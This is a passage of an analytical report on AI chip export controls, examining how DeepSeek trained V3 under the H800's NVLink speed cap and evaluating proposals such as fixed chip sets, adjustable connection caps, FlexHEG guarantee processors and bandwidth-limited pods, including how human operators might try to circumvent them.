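DeepSeek hid most of the remaining communication behind computing with a scheduling method called DualPipe. The system divides each batch into small portions and pairs one moving forward through the model with another moving backward. While the chips compute for one portion, the network carries data for the other. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this can completely hide both the expert traffic and the traffic between pipeline stages. The method requires two copies of the parameters, but this adds little to each chip's memory use because so many chips share the experts. Zhao and colleagues found that the chips still spent 2.1 seconds per step, or about 10%, waiting for other pipeline stages.

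How fast a link has to be for this to work depends on the chip and the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the paper on V3's successor, counts 6hd operations and 3h bytes of traffic for each expert that a token visits in the larger version of that model. Here h is the length of the token's representation and d is the expert's internal width. A chip that performs C operations per second needs 6hd/C seconds for the computing, and a link of speed B needs 3h/B seconds for the transfer. The computing can hide the transfer if

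B ≥ C / 2d

The required link speed therefore rises in proportion to the chip's computing power. But the developer chooses d, and doubling the width of the experts halves the required speed.

Moving the data took up part of each chip as well. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations. DeepSeek assigned 20 of them, or 15%, to communication. These units forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. DeepSeek wrote custom low-level instructions to stop this work from interfering with the calculations on the other 112. It considered this a poor use of the units and asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication.

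### Estimating the cost of the cap

The idle time and the diverted processing units give a rough upper estimate of the measurable losses. If H100s had eliminated both, a step would have taken about 15.2 seconds instead of 19.9, and the main run about 41 days instead of 54. That would have saved roughly 640,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

Only part of that loss can be due to the cap, because a cluster of H100s would also have had some idle time between pipeline stages and would have had to forward data between InfiniBand and NVLink.

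The capped link had capacity to spare in DeepSeek's design. At 160 GB/s, NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so it could forward 3.2 copies of a token in the time one copy took to arrive from another server. DeepSeek calculated that each token could have used up to 13 experts on four servers, instead of the eight V3 used, without any increase in communication time. The bottleneck was InfiniBand, which the cap didn't affect, so faster NVLink would not have helped this design much.

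But DeepSeek chose the design with the H800 in mind. With H100s it could have used tensor parallelism, fewer pipeline stages or more experts per server, and it might have trained a somewhat better model for the same money. We can't tell from the published measurements how much better. Zhao and colleagues report that the chips achieved 39% or 44% of their rated 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations in part of the model. These percentages are hard to compare with those from other runs because V3 did most of its calculations in FP8, which can be twice as fast as 16-bit.

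### A cluster with slow links by choice

DeepSeek had already worked with much slower connections. Its Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, designed in 2021 before the United States restricted link speeds, contains about 10,000 A100s. An and colleagues explain that they chose the plug-in PCIe version of the A100 to save money. Each server held eight chips and a single 200 Gb/s adapter, so each chip's share of the network was about 3 GB/s, a sixteenth of what the V3 cluster later provided. NVIDIA's standard server, the DGX-A100, had nine such adapters and connected all eight chips by NVLink.

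| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 design |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix operations per chip, trillions per second | 220 | 263 |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Price per server, relative | 60 | 100 |
| Network switches for the cluster | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of the cluster, relative | 50 | 100 |

An and colleagues summarise this as 80% of the performance at half the cost. But the performance figure comes from multiplying matrices on individual chips, so it shows that the plug-in cards were slower and doesn't measure the effect of slower links. Tests on growing numbers of chips are more useful for that. When DeepSeek increased the number of chips training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from 40 to 640, training became about 12 times faster, or 76% of the ideal 16-fold speed-up. For a 13-billion-parameter model, An and colleagues claim 91% of the ideal speed-up between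 64 and 512 chips, but their published step times give 82%.

These results depended on HFReduce, DeepSeek's replacement for NVIDIA's standard communication library. NVIDIA's library combined gradients at only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s on this hardware, partly because the servers' AMD processors handled direct transfers between GPUs and network adapters poorly. HFReduce instead copies the gradients over PCIe into the host's memory, where the host processor adds up those from all eight chips. The hosts then exchange the sums over the network and send the result back to the chips. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s without NVLink, and because it moves data through the host, a limit that covers only links between accelerators would not restrict it.

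An and colleagues say several dozen in-house developers built the software for a fraction of what the servers cost. A company buying 10,000 GPUs could afford that, but a smaller developer would have had to spread the same effort over far fewer chips.

DeepSeek moved away from the slowest links as its models grew. It added NVLink bridges between pairs of chips when it began training large language models. Faults in these bridges made up about 43% of the cluster's recorded GPU errors over a year. For large mixture-of-experts models, it planned servers with one network adapter per chip. A share of 3 GB/s per chip was enough for models of around 15 billion parameters, but DeepSeek evidently thought much more bandwidth was worth paying for before it trained V3.

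### Whether the cap failed

V3's performance is the main evidence that the cap failed. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The paper credits better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by other models) rather than the most advanced chips.

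This explanation doesn't fit V3 very well. The H800 kept nearly all of the H100's computing power for AI, so V3 is weak evidence that a developer can do without advanced chips. Much of the saving also came from the mixture-of-experts design, which a developer with H100s could have used too. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all its parameters for every token.

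On the other reading, the cap was a real but modest burden. DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism in training and had to put considerable engineering work into using the H800s efficiently. Some of that work would have been worthwhile on H100s too, because the network between servers was the tighter bottleneck. Later developers also have less of this work to do, since DeepSeek has released its communication software. This reading fits the published measurements better, but if the cap was meant to keep Chinese developers from training leading models, a burden this small means it still failed.

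DeepSeek's methods for training V3 relied on a network between servers that no rule had slowed down, so V3 does not show that a much lower cap would fail. If a cap had held each chip to 1 GB/s of traffic with other servers, sending 300 GB would have taken five minutes per step, far longer than the computation that could have run at the same time. DeepSeek would have had to train in a very different way.

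Having too few chips probably held DeepSeek back more than the slower links between them. Zhao and colleagues say that the network design could have supported 16,384 GPUs, but that DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't specify the constraints, though the end of legal H800 sales in 2023 is a likely one. Eight times as many chips would have helped DeepSeek far more than eliminating the measurable losses, which would have saved at most a quarter of its running time. Chatham House also accepts that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reports that engineers at DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers partly blamed shortages of computing capacity for slower research in 2026.

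### What DeepSeek has used since

The best public evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained its next model, released in April 2026 in two versions called V4-Flash and V4-Pro, on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips instead of H800s. This evidence comes from *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Unemployment Labs published in November 2026. In it, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue looked for traces of the random numbers that fill a model's parameters before training begins. Some of these numbers survive training almost unchanged, and their arrangement depends on how many streaming multiprocessors the chip has. DePue found that V3 matched the Hopper generation, which includes the H800, while V4-Flash matched Blackwell chips with 148 streaming multiprocessors and V4-Pro matched Blackwell chips with 152.

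DePue also tested the match for V4-Flash on physical chips. According to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of parameters, 445 of them exactly, and an H100 could not reproduce them. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The match identifies only the chip that generated the starting values, and DeepSeek could have moved the model to other hardware afterwards. It does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law to obtain them. Soha adds that by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs, and DePue's public code did not yet include data for V4-Pro. If DePue is right, V4 adds nothing to the evidence on link-speed caps, because NVLink on Blackwell is 4.5 times as fast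 as on the H800.

DeepSeek also tested V4's method of distributing experts on both NVIDIA chips and Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but this does not mean that it trained the model on both. A separate team led by Huawei gave V4 further training on about 1,000 Ascend chips, which took far less computing than training the model from scratch (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*).

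DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes this plan to a Chinese newspaper. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the training to take place in 2027, but the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources say it has already begun. The 2022 US threshold would not have limited the links on those chips, since Huawei makes them in China for Chinese customers.

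## The fixed set: chips that exchange data only with permitted peers

DeepSeek could combine 2,048 H800s in one cluster because the 2022 US rule limited the speed of each chip's links but not the number of chips a buyer connected. A fixed set limits the number instead. Chips in a small group exchange data with one another at full speed but can't exchange any with chips outside the group. O'Gara and colleagues trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in January 2024.

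### The export problem

Three months before the RAND paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed from its main test for export controls. This extended the controls to products poorly suited to large clusters, such as the RTX 4090 gaming card. According to its subtitle, the RAND paper aims to develop technical solutions to exempt items that would otherwise fall under ECCN 3A090 (advanced chips) or 4A090 (computers containing them). The government would have less reason to block the sale of a chip that could not be used in a large cluster.

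Ansari summarises the RAND design as allowing fast communication among a selected number of preauthorised chips while restricting bandwidth to everything else. NVLink on the H100 already provides the fast communication, but no product implements the restriction.

How strict a fixed set is depends on the size of the pod and the speed of its links to the outside. O'Gara, Kulp and their colleagues list both as open research questions. Ansari traces one figure for the outside speed, less than 1 GB/s, to a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security. That figure is hard to interpret until someone specifies whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod, a 72-fold difference for a pod of 72 chips.

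A pod has to be large enough to run the models that ordinary customers want, and those models keep growing. But a larger pod also gives every buyer more computing power for training. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 GB at one byte each, while eight H100s with 80 GB of memory apiece hold 640 GB. A customer who bought a fixed set of eight H100s in 2023 could not have fitted V3 into it at that precision when the model came out at the end of 2024. A pod of 72 chips would have had plenty of room, but also nine times as much computing power for training.

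A fixed set also does nothing to prevent smuggling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) classes networking limits as a restriction on how people use chips rather than a way of tracking them. A smuggled pod works as well in its new location as in the old one. But if the restriction holds, someone who smuggles a thousand eight-chip pods gets a thousand small machines instead of one cluster of 8,000 chips.

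### Assembling and checking a pod

O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which the manufacturer assembles chips into an integrated pod and authorises each one in advance to connect only with the others. The restriction relies on a root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds secret keys and on which all the other security checks depend. The H100 already has one. According to Ansari, NVIDIA fuses keys into the chip during manufacture, and the chip checks the signature on its firmware before starting.

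The chips then need a way to recognise one another. O'Gara and colleagues describe identity checks between chips only for the adjustable cap, but a fixed set would probably need something similar. When the pod starts up, one chip could send another a random number. The second chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature, which the first checks against a stored list of the pod's public keys. The two then swap roles. Because the number is different each time, an attacker can't pass the check by replaying an old signature, and a chip from another pod fails because its key isn't on the list.

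Chips would also test for unauthorised changes while in use. O'Gara and colleagues give modified firmware and additional chips as examples, and say a chip that detects such a change should be disabled. The chip could instead refuse the new connection and let the rest of the pod keep running, which would be enough if a technician had plugged a cable into the wrong rack. Disabling the chips is a stronger deterrent, but a faulty sensor or a failed firmware update could then shut down an expensive rack whose owner had done nothing wrong.

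The existing features are not strong enough to enforce a fixed set. Ansari quotes the RAND paper's warning that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". NVIDIA developed them mainly so that customers could share a cloud provider's machines safely, where an attacker usually has no access to the hardware. A company that wants to exceed an export limit does have access, because the chips are in its own building.

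O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could get around the fixed set without attacking the chips, by sending data over PCIe to the host processor and from there to chips in another pod. They expect this detour to reduce performance, and suggest lengthening the delay on PCIe connections to reduce it further. A longer delay would hamper tensor parallelism, which exchanges data hundreds of times per step, but would hardly affect data parallelism, which does so only once. The PCIe connection therefore needs a bandwidth limit too.

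### The adjustable cap

A fixed set can't change when the rules or the owner's permissions do. A company that obtains permission for a larger cluster would have to buy new hardware, and a government that decides it set the pod size too high can't reduce it. The adjustable cap is meant to solve this. Each chip carries a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data, and communicates with no more than a set number of them. Only an authorised party, such as a regulator, can change that number. Chips check the cap periodically and, if it has fallen, reduce or shut down their communication.

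A cap on each chip's peers does not necessarily limit the size of a cluster. Suppose each chip may have eight peers. In an eight-chip server, each chip uses seven of them for the other chips in the server and has one left for a chip in another server. This gives each server eight outside connections, so an owner can join any number of servers without any chip exceeding its cap. Even a cap of two peers would allow the chips to form a ring. They could average their gradients by passing portions around the ring, and each chip would send about twice its gradient's size in data, however long the ring was.

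O'Gara and colleagues also mention capping the total number of connected chips or their total bandwidth, which would avoid this problem. But a chip can't count the whole cluster by checking the identities of its direct neighbours. The regulator could instead sign a list of members for each group and let a chip belong to only one group at a time. The cap would then be the maximum length of the list. In effect, this is a fixed set whose members the regulator can change.

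An owner who expects the cap to be lowered could block the message from reaching the chips. The usual solution is to make permission expire unless it is renewed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences in which a security module ties the chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. In RAND's licensing scheme, Ansari reports, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance. An expiring cap could be milder and fall back to a small default pod, so that the owner could keep running finished models.

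### Controlling who receives the keys

An attacker could defeat an identity check made when chips connect by letting an authorised chip answer it and then redirecting the data to another chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a high-performance chip. Anyone can still connect a cable, but a chip without the right key receives only unreadable data. Whoever distributes the keys therefore decides which chips can work together.

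For a fixed set, the manufacturer would install keys in the pod's chips and never issue them to any other chips. If the cap were adjustable, the regulator would issue keys that expire. It could enlarge a group by giving keys to more chips and shrink it by not renewing some chips' keys. If all the chips in a pod shared one key, an attacker who extracted it from a single chip could read the whole pod's traffic and add outside chips. Giving each pair of chips its own key would limit the damage, and a pod of 72 chips would need 2,556 keys, a manageable number.

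The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic using AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects any alteration of the data. NVLink on the H100 is about seven times as fast as PCIe, so protecting it as well would take about seven times as much encryption capacity. If manufacturers don't add that capacity, O'Gara and colleagues suggest identity checks at random intervals instead, but they expect these to be less secure.

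Manufacturers have a commercial reason to encrypt the links between chips. Customers can use the encryption to protect their models and training data from theft. O'Gara and colleagues say it is also likely to be necessary for confidential computing, which shields data during processing, when several GPUs are used together. Some products already authenticate chips and switches to one another for this purpose. In a commercial product, though, the customer usually controls which chips can join the group. A connection limit would need almost the same circuits but would have to take that control away.

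Encryption also conflicts with a feature of NVIDIA's NVLink switches, which can add up partial results in transit, because a switch can't add numbers it can't decrypt. The pod would have to do without this feature or give the switches keys. If the switches had keys, the limit would depend on their security as well as the chips'.

The host processor poses a similar problem because it has to read some of what the chip produces, such as text generated by a model. A regulator could allow readable data to leave the pod only at low speed, which would be enough for text but far too slow for gradients. The owner would also want to save copies of a partly trained model on outside storage. Those copies could leave at full speed if they were encrypted so that only chips in the same pod could decrypt them.

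### A secure processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which encloses the AI chip in a tamper-proof casing with a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would check how the owner uses the chip and could also enforce rules. In Ansari's account, it sits between the chip and the outside world and monitors all instructions and data transfers. To enforce a fixed set, it would check the destination of outgoing data against a list of permitted chips, then encrypt the data for that destination if it is listed or block the transfer if it is not. Inspectors could change the rule by replacing the list, without replacing the AI chip.

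The proposal leaves open who would control the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. If several governments had to approve a change, no single government could enlarge its own pods or shrink a rival's. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), distinguishes agreements based on verification from those based on enforced rules. A verification-based agreement could require only that chips prove which peers they had used, and inspectors could then follow up on violations. This would be less disruptive when an identity check failed by mistake, but it would not stop a government that had decided to leave the agreement.

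Speed is a serious obstacle. Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would reduce performance. On NVIDIA's Rubin generation, NVLink and the fast link to the host together carry 5,400 GB/s, counting both directions. The guarantee processor might avoid handling every byte by distributing keys and leaving the encryption to dedicated circuits, but those circuits would also have to be inside the protected casing.

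The designers also expect their first versions to fall short of the project's aims. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) called for a fully open-source design that could resist tampering even by states. In the later proposal, as Ansari quotes it, the designers are confident that "some variant" is feasible but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security. The casing would erase the chip's secrets if it detected an intrusion, and could permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. The designers say it could take several years to reach a high standard of physical security.

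### Fixed sets as a route to easier exports

Two American proposals would reward manufacturers for building in such restrictions. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt exported hardware with those features from new restrictions. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from 2025, proposes a similar scheme that would certify secure chips. Certified chips would remain subject to existing export controls, but new controls would apply only to less secure chips.

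The playbook lists selling chips in fixed sets, together with a bandwidth bottleneck, as one possible way to prevent unauthorised training. A manufacturer might instead qualify with other features, such as expiring licences, and the certifying agency would have to decide which were good enough.

This approach gives manufacturers a reason to pay for development, since a secure chip would have a larger market. It also relies heavily on the certificate. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in these mechanisms before relaxing export controls, and would probably want to keep other safeguards. An agency certifying a fixed set would need to let outside specialists attack sample pods, because a weakness discovered after export could affect every pod of the same design. It could not rely on the manufacturer's word, as the public had to with the A800.

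### Failed chips and mixed networks

Operators of large clusters regularly have to replace failed chips, which O'Gara and colleagues consider a particular challenge for fixed sets. If 5% of chips failed each year and were not replaced, a pod of 72 would lose between three and four in the first year and have about 59 left after four. Only about a fifth of eight-chip pods would go four years without losing a chip. Customers are unlikely to accept such losses when an ordinary server can be repaired by replacing a part.

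The manufacturer could authorise a replacement by signing a message that removes one chip from the pod's list and adds another. Without the removal, an owner could report working chips as broken and gradually enlarge the pod. The message would also need a serial number so that the owner could not use it twice. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question, and any such mechanism gives attackers a way to change a set that was supposed to be fixed. A simpler option is to include spares from the start. Authorising 76 chips for a pod of 72 would cover roughly the first year of failures in this example, but it would also allow a pod about 6% larger than intended.

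Customers also arrange their networks differently and buy equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management software. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that existing management systems could enforce limits across all these combinations. This objection is weaker when the chip itself encrypts the data, since most network equipment can carry encrypted data without reading it. Rack-scale products also weaken it, because an NVL72 rack already has a clear boundary that a regulator could use as the edge of a pod. But any fixed set would severely restrict customers whose clusters normally span many racks, and they would have to seek an exemption or buy a different product.

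### The time needed and the risk of attack

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip governance mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. The estimate is not specific to fixed sets. If development began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and the mechanisms would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Low-communication training will have had years to improve by the time the chips go on sale, so an outside link speed that seems safe when engineers begin the design could be too high by then.

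Some of the work could happen sooner, since O'Gara and colleagues say certain mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers that use security features already in the chips. But firmware can't add encryption circuits to NVLink ports that lack them, and owners of existing chips have no reason to install an update that restricts their hardware. Every major manufacturer also has to adopt the mechanism. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that all the latest chips come from states that have joined an agreement and can therefore require such features. Huawei already produces chips in China, so this assumption holds only if China joins.

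Being able to change a limit creates further risks. An attacker might steal the regulator's signing key, persuade an official to misuse it, or send chips forged instructions to raise the cap. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether anyone can build adjustable limits that moderately resourced attackers couldn't easily bypass. Requiring several signatures would make theft harder. The chips could also accept reductions remotely but require an inspector's visit for increases, so a stolen key could cause only unwanted shutdowns.

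The main political objection is the risk of unwanted shutdowns. Ansari argues that many states will refuse chips that a foreign authority can disable remotely, because this gives that authority leverage over them. A fixed set has an advantage here because nobody needs control over the chips after the sale. It still needs a way to replace failed chips, but a buyer who fell out with the manufacturer would lose only the supply of replacements.

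Attackers can also tamper with the chip itself. Ansari thinks that even a state with a specialised laboratory could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one, and considers a flaw inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger. The expense of altering many chips would help protect a rule that every chip enforces separately, such as a licence to operate. It would give less protection to a connection limit, because an attacker might need to alter only a few devices that relay data between pods.

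### How close the mechanism is to working

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 kinds of hardware governance on a four-level scale. Ansari gave chip-level networking limits the lowest rating, "speculative", which is for concepts without a clear path to implementation, and rated limits imposed by external network equipment higher, as "near-term".

The rating for chip-level limits may be too pessimistic about the engineering. Ansari classifies attestation based on existing commercial hardware as near-term and FlexHEG's verifiable claims as requiring research and development. A fixed set could use both, and O'Gara and colleagues describe a plausible way to enforce one using encryption. Part of the difference comes from Ansari's method, which rated the most advanced publicly documented version of each mechanism and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The rating is therefore good evidence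 that nobody has published a working prototype, but weaker evidence that one would be especially hard to build.

Ansari is also only partly right that no published work has quantified which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had already calculated how much a slow link would delay training, although their calculation does not establish what other scientific users would need.

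The more recent *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents circuits that slow a GPU down while it is running, but it does not fill the engineering gap because none of its controls limits the links between chips. The four chosen controls act on memory inside the chip: the size, delay and bandwidth of a cache shared by all the processing units, and access to the smaller memory within each unit. In simulations of an A100 running language models, cutting these resources to an eighth, or making the cache delay eight times longer, reduced performance by up to 80%. The paper also tests slowing the "interconnect", which here means the network inside a single chip. An owner could still compensate for throttled chips by connecting more of them.

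One of the circuits might nevertheless be useful for a connection limit. It lets the cache send a response only when a counter has issued a credit, and it needs about 260 one-bit storage cells for each section of the cache. Ma and Forzani say designers could adapt it to other data buffers in the GPU. A similar circuit on an outgoing link would probably be very small compared with the rest of the chip. For a fixed set, however, the link has to be slow for outsiders and fast for members of the pod, so the chip must first identify what is at the other end. Ma and Forzani also assume that attackers cannot alter the chip's circuits, and a government exporting a fixed set could not safely assume that about the buyer.

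## Slow links between fast pods: a limit worked out in numbers

A fixed set built into the chips would take years to develop and would not cover any chip already sold. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing chips by moving the limit into the network equipment around them, where inspectors can check it. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for AI treaties and found similar limits, on bandwidth or delay, in five. Scher and Thiergart also calculated what the limit might be for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

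### The arrangement

The proposal assumes an agreement between governments that bans training runs above a certain size. Data-centre operators would divide their chips into pods of perhaps 128, and chips inside a pod would keep their fast links. All traffic into or out of a pod would pass through a device with a physical switch, which allows either about 1 Mb/s or a normal data-centre speed such as 400 Gb/s.

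In the slow position, the pod can still answer users but can't exchange gradients with other pods fast enough to make training a large model practical. The operator can therefore cite its wiring to support a claim that it isn't training one.

Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, which is more than eight H100s can hold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that running the best models of 2024 requires at least around ten chips, but larger pods run models more efficiently. They chose pods of 128 chips because Meta used that many H100s for each copy of Llama 3.1 during most of its training. A government that also wanted to prevent operators from running very large models could require much smaller pods, such as four chips each.

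### The calculation for Llama 3.1

Scher and Thiergart put Llama's gradient at 812 GB and its step time at 6.2 seconds. With data parallelism, each pod therefore needs 131 GB/s in each direction.

The step time is realistic. Meta's batch of about 16 million tokens kept 128 pods of 128 chips busy. Each H100 ran at about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, based on the number of operations per token that DeepSeek's engineers calculated for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's H800s ran at a similar percentage of their rated speed.

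Text needs far less bandwidth than gradients. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify each one. In Meta's tests, 16 GPUs read about 5,000 tokens per second. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s. Writing is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second for 16 GPUs, or 17 KB/s for the pod. As a check, Scher and Thiergart calculated how much text a pod reads during training and got 45 KB/s. Dividing 131 GB/s by the highest text figure, 85 KB/s, gives their ratio of about 1.5 million between gradients and text.

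The scaling from 16 chips to 128 is a weak point because chips in a larger pod may each process more tokens. Scher and Thiergart call this a major source of error, since developers publish little about large inference clusters.

### Setting the cap

Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer trying to evade the limit could make each gradient 100 times smaller and exchange gradients 100 times less often than in ordinary training. A pod would then send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. They describe this adjustment as rough and a large source of error, because they simply multiplied savings from separate experiments.

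A later simulation gives the figure some support. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated that training over 100 Mb/s (12.5 MB/s) internet connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place. Rahman modelled groups of about 16 chips instead of 128, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but both imply that a cap of around 100 Mb/s would be too loose.

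Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction. This is slightly more than text needs and about a hundredth of what low-communication training needs.

| Traffic for a pod of 128 H100s | Speed in one direction |
|---|---|
| Gradients, ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients, low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB/s |
| Text read by the finished model | 85 KB/s |
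| Text written by the finished model | 17 KB/s |

Under the cap, sending one compressed gradient takes 18 hours, while the computing between exchanges takes about ten minutes. So all 128 pods together would do little more work than a single pod. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so Meta's cluster would have needed about 70 days at full speed and about 20 years under the cap.

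Operators could tighten the cap further by setting separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic. A pod that mostly generates long answers receives little text and sends its output slowly. If its outgoing traffic were limited to 17 KB/s, sending one compressed gradient would take five and a half days.

No cap of this kind limits training inside a pod. In 2025, Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, drafted a treaty under which a new model could use at most 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the speed Meta achieved, a pod of 128 H100s could perform that many in about 230 days without sending any gradients to another pod. A pod of 16 H100s would need about five years.

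The draft treaty requires operators to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the treaty counts machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 Gb/s in total. That threshold is 25,000 times the cap Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024. The treaty uses link speed to decide which chips need monitoring, whereas their cap would slow down chips that inspectors already monitor.

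### Splitting one model across pods

The cap comes from a calculation about data parallelism, so Scher and Thiergart also tested it against pipeline parallelism. The margin is smaller here because pods exchange activations instead of gradients. Llama 3.1 represents each token as 16,384 numbers, which take up about 33 KB at 2 bytes each. That is about 15,000 times the size of the token, compared with a ratio of 1.5 million for gradients.

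In their example, an operator claims to be running finished models on 128 pods but is secretly training one model 128 times deeper than Llama. The operator has designed it to pass only 5,000 numbers, or 10,000 bytes, per token between pods. A link of 125 KB/s can carry 12.5 tokens per second. Meta's cluster processed about 2.6 million tokens per second when it trained Llama. If the operator could compress the activations a hundredfold, throughput would rise to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's cluster.

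This comparison makes the cap look stronger than it is, because a model 128 times deeper needs about 128 times as much computing per token. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second. The cap alone would slow the run about 1,600-fold without compression. With compression, the slowdown would be only 16-fold, well short of the hundredfold target.

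The example still poses little threat. After three years the model would have used as much computing as Llama 3.1 but been trained on less than a hundredth as much text, far too little for its size. The hundredfold compression comes from experiments on gradients, and activations may not compress as well. Pipeline training can't save bandwidth by communicating less often, because every token passes through every pod. But the result depends on how large and narrow the model is, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that new designs could reduce the traffic. They say a proper limit would have to account for other forms of parallelism.

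### Loading a model through a slow link

The cap would be very inconvenient for honest operators, because a pod has to load a model before running it. Llama 3.1 is about as large as its gradient, and loading it at 125 KB/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart accept that this would make the chips unusable. They propose letting each pod switch to high speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, and leave the details to future work.

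Those details matter. At 400 Gb/s, the model loads in 16 seconds. Averaged over 48 hours, that transfer is 4.7 MB/s, almost 40 times the cap. A link left open for 45 seconds could carry as much data as the low-communication training run would need in two days.

The timing of the traffic still protects the limit to some extent. The training run in the example exchanges gradients every ten minutes or so. If it could do so only when the fast link opened, each pod would have to take about 28,000 steps on its own between exchanges, compared with 500 in the most extreme experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite. A 70-day run would include only 35 exchanges.

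A long period at high speed is more dangerous, because the pods could spend it training together normally. A hundredfold slowdown allows this for only 1% of the time, or just under half an hour in every 48 hours, so a full hour would be about twice the limit. At 400 Gb/s per pod, the developer would have to compress Llama's gradients to about a third of their size to keep the chips busy, which is much easier than the hundredfold compression in the example.

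The device should therefore count data as well as time, and switch back to the slow speed once the declared model has passed through. It could also allow the fast speed only for incoming data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) point out in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that loading a model moves data only into the pod, whereas training has to move data both ways. If outgoing traffic stayed at 1 Mb/s, a pod could send 21.6 GB in 48 hours, enough for only two or three compressed gradients.

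This restriction would also affect an operator with permission to train small models. A finished model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, so it would take about 36 hours to leave the pod. Copies of a partly trained model would take at least as long to send out, but the operator could keep them on disks inside the pod instead. It could then restart training after a fault without waiting for the next high-speed period.

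Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose sending the model first to a server that the inspectors trust, which would check that the model is allowed before passing it on. This would prevent an operator from disguising an averaged gradient as a new model. But the operator would have to let the inspectors' server handle its model, which would make the proposal less attractive to rival governments.

### Checking the cables

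Inspectors would have to confirm that the slow link is the pod's only connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart propose random visits and permanent security cameras, which would show whether anyone had moved a cable or the switch. They also want to monitor the supply of network equipment, because someone could tamper with an approved cable to make it faster. The link would need special equipment, because an ordinary Ethernet cable carries at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times the cap.

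Pods could also send data to each other by radio. A transmitter as fast as a 5G phone, at around 500 Mb/s, could carry nearly five times as much data as the low-communication training run needs. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The cages could add considerably to the cost, which would otherwise be mainly inspectors' wages and the development of the switching device. Scher and Thiergart rate the whole arrangement as highly feasible within two years, and say that plugging and unplugging cables by hand would be enough at first.

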